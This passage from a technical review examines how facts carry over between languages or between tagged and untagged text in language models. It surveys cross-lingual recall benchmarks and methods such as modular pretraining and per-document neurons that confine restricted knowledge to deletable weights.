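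The third row shows how hard it is to build a proper filtered model. Deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the answer left Persian accuracy at 40.0%, and the model got 30.1% of the facts right in Persian even when it was wrong in English. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model connected subjects and answers in neighbouring sentences. Removing unrelated text had no clear effect on accuracy, so the smaller corpus does not explain the drop in the fourth row.

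Facts about subjects that were common in the English text transferred better to Persian. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, Persian accuracy was near chance, even for facts the model had got right in English. Accuracy rose to 46–51% for subjects that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times, but the model trained on all the Persian text scored 82% at the top of that range.

Removing a tag changes much less than this experiment did.

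| | Blum and colleagues' languages | English to Persian | Removing a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of names | Same | Different | Same |
| Spelling of answers | Same | Different | Same |
| Other words | Different | Different | Same |
| What reveals the source | Every template word | Nearly every word | The tag |

In the fourth row of the accuracy table, the model had never seen the subject's name in Persian letters, so it first had to identify the person in the question. Accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0% when the model was shown the name in neutral Persian sentences, but nothing in those sentences linked the Persian name to the English one. An untagged question about Ingrid Tvedal avoids this difficulty, so the low figure for Persian is a poor estimate of how much would transfer across a tag.

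### How large models do

Commercial developers rarely let anyone remove facts from their training data, so tests of the largest models have to rely on facts that are probably rare in all but one language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *ECLeKTic*, from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. It has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in Germany, and only the German Wikipedia had an article about him.

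Its main measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language and another language. A second measure isolates transfer by counting only the questions that the model answers correctly in the source language. It is the share of those that the model also answers correctly in another language. We call this the carry-over rate. (It was introduced as a transfer score, but it involves no filtered or plain model.) In early 2025, GPT-4o had the highest rate, 67.0%, followed by Gemini 2.0 Pro with 65.0%. Models transferred facts more readily between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the rate was 100% from German to Indonesian and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

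Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* The highest carry-over rate was 78.0%, for Gemini 3 Flash. They argue that this rate exaggerates progress. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, independently in each language, would have a carry-over rate of only 50%, even though language makes no difference to its accuracy. If the model became more reliable in all languages together, the rate would rise even though transfer was already perfect.

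Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line to the success rates. A score of 80 means that the success rate in the other languages is about 80% of the rate in the source language.

| Model | Carry-over rate | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 82.2 |
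| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 | 84.6 |

By the adjusted score, Gemini 3 Flash was only slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger GPT-OSS model was about the same as the smaller one. Much of the apparent improvement came from more reliable recall of the facts in the source language. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering made a much bigger difference, which suggests that some facts were in the weights but hard to retrieve in a single step.

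In the adjusted scores, a difference in script also reduces the transfer of facts much more than the transfer of skills. Averaged over all the models, the ECLeKTic score was 79.1 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 89.6 and 89.1. Recent models scored almost perfectly on the mathematics and on a set of academic questions that require reasoning, although some of these models may have trained on the test questions. A model doesn't need a particular name to activate a skill, and it can learn the skill from many documents in every language.

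The Persian experiment suggests less carry-over than these results do. This may be partly because its model was small. Goldman and colleagues found that the carry-over rate of Qwen 2.5 models rose quickly with size up to about 14 billion weights and slowly after that. But ECLeKTic cannot show that a model saw a fact in only one language. A Japanese web page may mention Tobias Meister even if the Japanese Wikipedia has no article about him, and the model would then answer without any transfer. In the main test of the Persian experiment, the researchers guarded against this by deleting every Persian sentence that named the subject.

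### Shared features and failed recall

Studies of large models' internals show that they share a good deal of their processing between languages, even though they fail to carry over a fifth or more of what they know. In 2025, Anthropic asked its Claude models for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced which internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) produced the answer. In each language, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and activated a feature for largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Larger models shared more, with Claude 3.5 Haiku sharing more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. Grosse and colleagues' measurements also showed influence crossing languages more strongly in larger models.

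*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found that the languages shared representations even when none of them, including English, dominated the training data. The output language depended on a small set of features in the final layers, and changing those features changed the language of the answer.

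These findings are compatible with poor recall because the two involve different steps. "Small" and "opposite" are common words in every language, so a model has many chances to connect their translations. To recall who dubs Brad Pitt, it needs a rarer connection, from an unfamiliar spelling of his name to the facts it stored about him. Shared features for dubbing, films and Germany help little if the question doesn't activate those facts.

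Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that names are the main obstacle. When they left ECLeKTic questions in the other language but wrote the names as in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the lost accuracy. But an unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent a correct answer. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a sacred hill in India, in almost every language, although its name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

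Hints also help. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its carry-over rate rose from 62.3% to 70.0%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8%, though a title can give away part of the answer. When they put the relevant passage in the prompt, still in the source language, the rate reached 96.0%. The model could therefore read one language and answer in another almost perfectly, and the difficulty was retrieving the fact from its weights.

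The language of the model's reasoning has a smaller effect. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, machine-translated exam questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic sources into English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 71.7% of the Chinese questions correctly in Chinese and 61.2% in English. Telling it to think in Chinese raised its score on the English versions to 64.4%. The same instruction made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini. Translation errors may also explain some of the original gap.

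Even when a question in another language retrieves the right fact, the signal may be weaker than in the source language. Piratla and colleagues distinguish this weaker access from having no access to the fact, in which case the model's answers in the other language should be unrelated to its answers in the source language. With weaker access, the same answer should remain the most likely, but with less certainty. They model this by shrinking the logits of all the possible answers by the same factor.

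To tell the two apart, they asked each ECLeKTic question ten times in each language, used a program to turn the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and averaged the vectors for each language. Averaging should bring the languages closer together if the answers merely vary more, but not if they centre on something different. For about 90% of the questions, the averages were about as close as correct answers in different languages normally are. This comparison depends on how well the vectors capture small differences in meaning, but questions whose answer is a year gave supporting evidence. The more consistently a model answered such a question in the source language, the more often its most common answer was the same in both languages.

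The two-weight model also predicts that removing a tag shrinks the logits. At α = 1, "Bergen" kept a probability of 69% without the tag. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, a tester who asked once about each of a thousand chemists would count more than 300 errors and might conclude that the model could recall many of the birthplaces only when the prompt was tagged. Asking ten times about each chemist and taking the most common answer would recover nearly all the birthplaces, because the wrong answers are spread over nine cities.

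## Experiments that separate the weights

If tagged facts transfer because the model processes tagged and untagged text with the same weights, a model that shares fewer weights between the two should transfer less. Language researchers ran the first experiments of this kind to find out why a model trained on several languages could learn a task in one and perform it in another.

### Sharing only some layers

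Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, trained eight-layer models on English and one other language to fill in hidden words, as BERT does. They then fine-tuned each model on English examples of a task and tested it in the other language. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

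In some models, each language had its own word vectors, its own copy of the lower layers, or both. Every sentence still passed through eight layers.

| What each language had to itself | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| Its vocabulary only | 72.1% | 67.5% | 67.7% |
| Word vectors | 72.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| Word vectors and layers 1–3 | 69.2% | 61.7% | 56.4% |
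| Layers 1–6 | 61.9% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Word vectors and layers 1–6 | 51.6% | 35.8% | 34.4% |

Removing the common vocabulary lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, while separating the layers lowered them far more. In the last row, the scores for Russian and Chinese were close to guessing even though the languages still shared the top two layers. Sharing some weights is therefore not enough. Text in different languages also has to reach the shared layers in a form they can process in the same way, which evidently happened more often with French.

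Fine-tuning taught the models a task in English and changed only the shared layers, so the experiment measured the transfer of a skill. It did not test whether the models could recall facts that appeared only in the English text.

### Two copies of English

A network that shares all its layers between languages can also represent them separately. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, made a copy of English in which every token had a new number, so the copy kept the original's grammar and meanings but shared no tokens with it. They trained BERT models of two sizes on the New Testament in both versions, then used the models' internal vectors to match each word and sentence with its counterpart, with a score of 1 for perfect matching.

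| Change to the training | Small model | Model 12 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate position vectors and special tokens, no random words from the other version | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in the copy | 0.01 | not tested |
| A different half of the text for each version | 0.25 | not tested |

Position vectors encode where a token stands in the sentence. BERT's training method replaces some words with random ones from the whole vocabulary, so words from one version turn up in sentences from the other. Removing these small links between the versions barely affected how well the models predicted their training text, but the models then had almost no common representation of the two versions. Blum and colleagues later saw languages separate within shared weights for a different reason, when the language was a good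 clue to the answer.

Dufter and Schütze suspect that a network with few weights has to find what the two versions have in common, while one with spare capacity can store them separately. The matching score rose in the small model while its predictions were still improving, but in the wide model most of the rise came after overfitting began.

This doesn't mean that today's large models should keep tagged and untagged text apart. The wide model was trained on only 17,000 sentences per version, and Dufter and Schütze think it would be difficult to build a model with that much spare capacity for the 104 Wikipedias used to train multilingual BERT. The influence and feature studies also found more sharing between languages in larger models. The other changes did matter with real languages. When Dufter and Schütze removed the three points of contact from a model of English, German and Hindi, its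 accuracy on the sentence task fell from 57% to 37% in German and from 45% to 38% in Hindi, but only from 75% to 74% in English.

A tag removes none of these points of contact, since the tagged biographies use the same tokens, positions and word order as everything else.

### Separate models and a map between them

Conneau and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model for each language and found that a rotation could roughly line up the models' internal vectors. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) extended this finding to models that predict the next token. The main models had 125 million weights each and covered nine languages. Each model trained on text in one language, and English made up at most 0.1% of the other languages' data.

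Let the rows of X and Y be two models' vectors for the same sentences in translation. The rotation W is the solution to

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

Under this condition, W can rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. The researchers fitted W on about 4,000 pairs of sentences and tested it on other pairs. The nearest vector in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without W.

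They then used the rotation to move factual content between models. For example, they ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and took its vectors at "France". In a German prompt about another country, they replaced the German model's vectors at that country's name with the rotated English ones. A trial succeeded if this made "Paris" more probable. The rotated vectors succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 98% for vectors from the German model itself and about 50% for random ones. Across five languages, their success rate ranged from 66% to 85%. Unrotated English vectors did worse than random ones.

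These figures count any rise in probability, however small. The researchers also chose the layers for the swap separately for each language, partly based on how well the rotated vectors worked. German text also mentions that Paris is the capital of France, so the English vectors may have supplied only the country, and the capital may have come from the German model's own weights.

Even so, the result separates similar representations from shared weights, which usually occur together in a single network. The English and German models had similar representations, but a training step on English text changed nothing in the German model, so the gradient overlap between them was exactly zero. English knowledge reached the German model only when an experimenter fitted a map on translated sentences and inserted the vectors by hand. Knowledge can carry over without this intervention when a network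 processes tagged and untagged text with the same weights.

### Modules for unwanted documents

The closest test on documents that a developer might want to restrict comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to every MLP layer for each restricted subject. If h is the layer's input, its output is

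output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The training program always updates the module but only sometimes updates the general weights, which include the core and the attention layers. On general text, it always updates the general weights and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the general weights work with or without one. A developer can then withhold virology knowledge by deleting the virology module.

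The two-weight model shows why skipping updates should help. Let w be a general weight and v a weight in the module, and suppose that the program updates w in only a fraction p of the steps. Then w grows p times as fast as before, and training ends at

w = py / (p + α²)

When α = 1, deleting the module leaves 50% of the learned score at p = 1, 23% at p = 0.3 and 0% at p = 0.

Roland and colleagues measured a model's performance on a given kind of text by its compute ratio, the fraction of training that an ordinary model, trained on everything, needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the ordinary model's final loss, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model's loss halfway through training.

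Their first model had 26 million weights and trained on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data that contained the other 44 topics and at most one of these four.

| Stories | GRAM | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| 44 general topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Restricted topics, module on or stories kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
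| Restricted topics, module deleted or stories filtered out | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In one example, a boy called Samuel hears a whirring sound outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien, and with the module deleted, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. Most of what a model must learn to predict a story about aliens is also in the other stories, which is why the filtered models can reach a value as high as 0.78 on topics missing from their training data.

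The second model had 800 million weights. It trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised software. Deleting modules again left the model close to models trained on filtered data, and it took one training run instead of the five needed for filtering. In a few sample sentences, deletion raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "fission" and "scission" and hardly at all on ordinary words. Evidently, the general weights still held the model's knowledge of English, while much of its specialist knowledge depended on the modules.

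The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains as size increased. Roland and colleagues point out that this decline is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and that larger models still predicted the removed domains better in absolute terms. The researchers ran each method only once at each of the two largest sizes. Models with deleted modules also resisted later fine-tuning about as well as filtered models did.

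### Which change reduced the transfer

Unlike tagging, GRAM gives restricted text extra weights, limits how often that text updates the general weights, and then deletes the extra weights. Roland and colleagues compared it with ordinary training, filtering, two kinds of fine-tuning, an unlearning method and an earlier modular design, but not with an ordinary network trained on the same documents with a tag. The main results therefore can't show how much more knowledge would have carried over if the documents had only been tagged.

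One additional experiment with the story model isolates part of the difference. It kept the architecture fixed and varied only how often restricted stories updated the general weights.

| Compute ratio | Never updated | Always updated |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Restricted topics, module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Restricted topics, module deleted | 0.69 | 0.89 |

With the module deleted, the ratio for restricted topics rose by 0.20 when restricted stories always updated the general weights. Part of this rise probably reflects a better model overall, but the ratio for general topics rose by only 0.07. Taking the filtered models' 0.78 as the floor and the ordinary model's 1 as the ceiling gives a rough transfer score for the last column:

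(0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.5

At the 30% setting used in the main story experiment, the score is about zero. This is the most direct evidence on unwanted text that transfer depends on updates to shared weights. (The match with the 50% from the two-weight model is a coincidence, because nothing in the experiment sets α to 1.)

One of the fine-tuning baselines separated the weights more strictly. It trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small LoRA addition for each restricted domain, so the restricted documents could not affect the general weights. With a model of 800 million weights, this method performed about as well as GRAM.

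All these scores measure how well a model predicts text on a subject, so they would reflect changes in vocabulary or style as well as lost facts. None of the tests checked whether the model could recall a specific fact like Ingrid Tvedal's birthplace.

### Documents that the labels miss

Filtering is the usual baseline for removing knowledge, as it was in O'Brien and colleagues' work on biological weapons, but it depends on finding the documents. According to figures cited in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), when that project's classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data.

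Separate weights can partly make up for missing labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a model with 400 million weights. Filtering treated unlabelled virology as general text, and the filtered model's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.85. GRAM switched on and updated every module for unlabelled text, and its ratio after deletion was 0.60.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect more precisely. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units in each layer of an ordinary transformer, and let text labelled as unwanted update almost nothing else. They trained the model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating the Spanish as unwanted. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary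 model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

When the researchers measured gradients without restricting updates, Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights. Once the labelled documents have established where Spanish is processed, unlabelled Spanish tends to update the same weights. But Spanish is an easy case because nearly every word identifies it. A page from the gossip site that was missed in labelling might look too much like other biographies to be processed mainly by the reserved weights.

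### Facts that settle outside the shared weights

In another recent method, every document updates the shared weights, but many facts do not stay there. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model with a billion weights trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 neurons that were active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the article's title picked 100 neurons from the pool to be active as well. Each pool neuron was therefore active for about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of 100 was unique to an article.

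To remove an article, the researchers switched off its combination and used that of the most similar article instead. They measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to a question to the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. For most facts found in only one article, this ratio fell close to zero, while facts found in several articles were largely unaffected. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article. Some facts from a single article survived, but the retrained model could usually answer questions about those too, presumably by inferring them from other articles.

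Ghosal and colleagues explain this as a competition between the shared neurons and each article's own. A fact in one article sends the same training signal to both, but the shared neurons also receive updates from every other article, which disturb what they have just learned. The article's own neurons suffer less interference, so they learn the fact first. The error then disappears, and later updates gradually erase what the shared neurons had learned. In the neural race reduction, the shared path wins because many examples train it. Here an arbitrary fact appears in only one article, so the shared neurons lack that advantage and still suffer more interference.

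The method also worked for a group of documents. The researchers trained another model on web text sorted into 5,000 topics, with the seven Harry Potter books as another group. With the books' neurons off, the model did no better on the text of the books, or on questions about them, than a model trained without the books. A gossip site with a thousand biographies would be a similar group.

Updating a shared weight therefore need not cause lasting transfer if the network has somewhere better to store the fact. GRAM's story model kept about half of the gap when restricted stories always updated its general weights, but this may not conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. GRAM's score covered everything in the stories, much of it useful for other topics, whereas Ghosal and colleagues could separate facts found in one article from those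 found in several. Their Wikipedia model was also trained for seven passes over its data, which gave leaked facts more time to fade, while the story model was trained for one.

For Tvedal's birthplace, the crucial difference is that the training program switched on some of these models' neurons only for certain documents. An ordinary network trained on tagged documents would have to develop such neurons by itself, and doing so would not lower its loss on the biographies.
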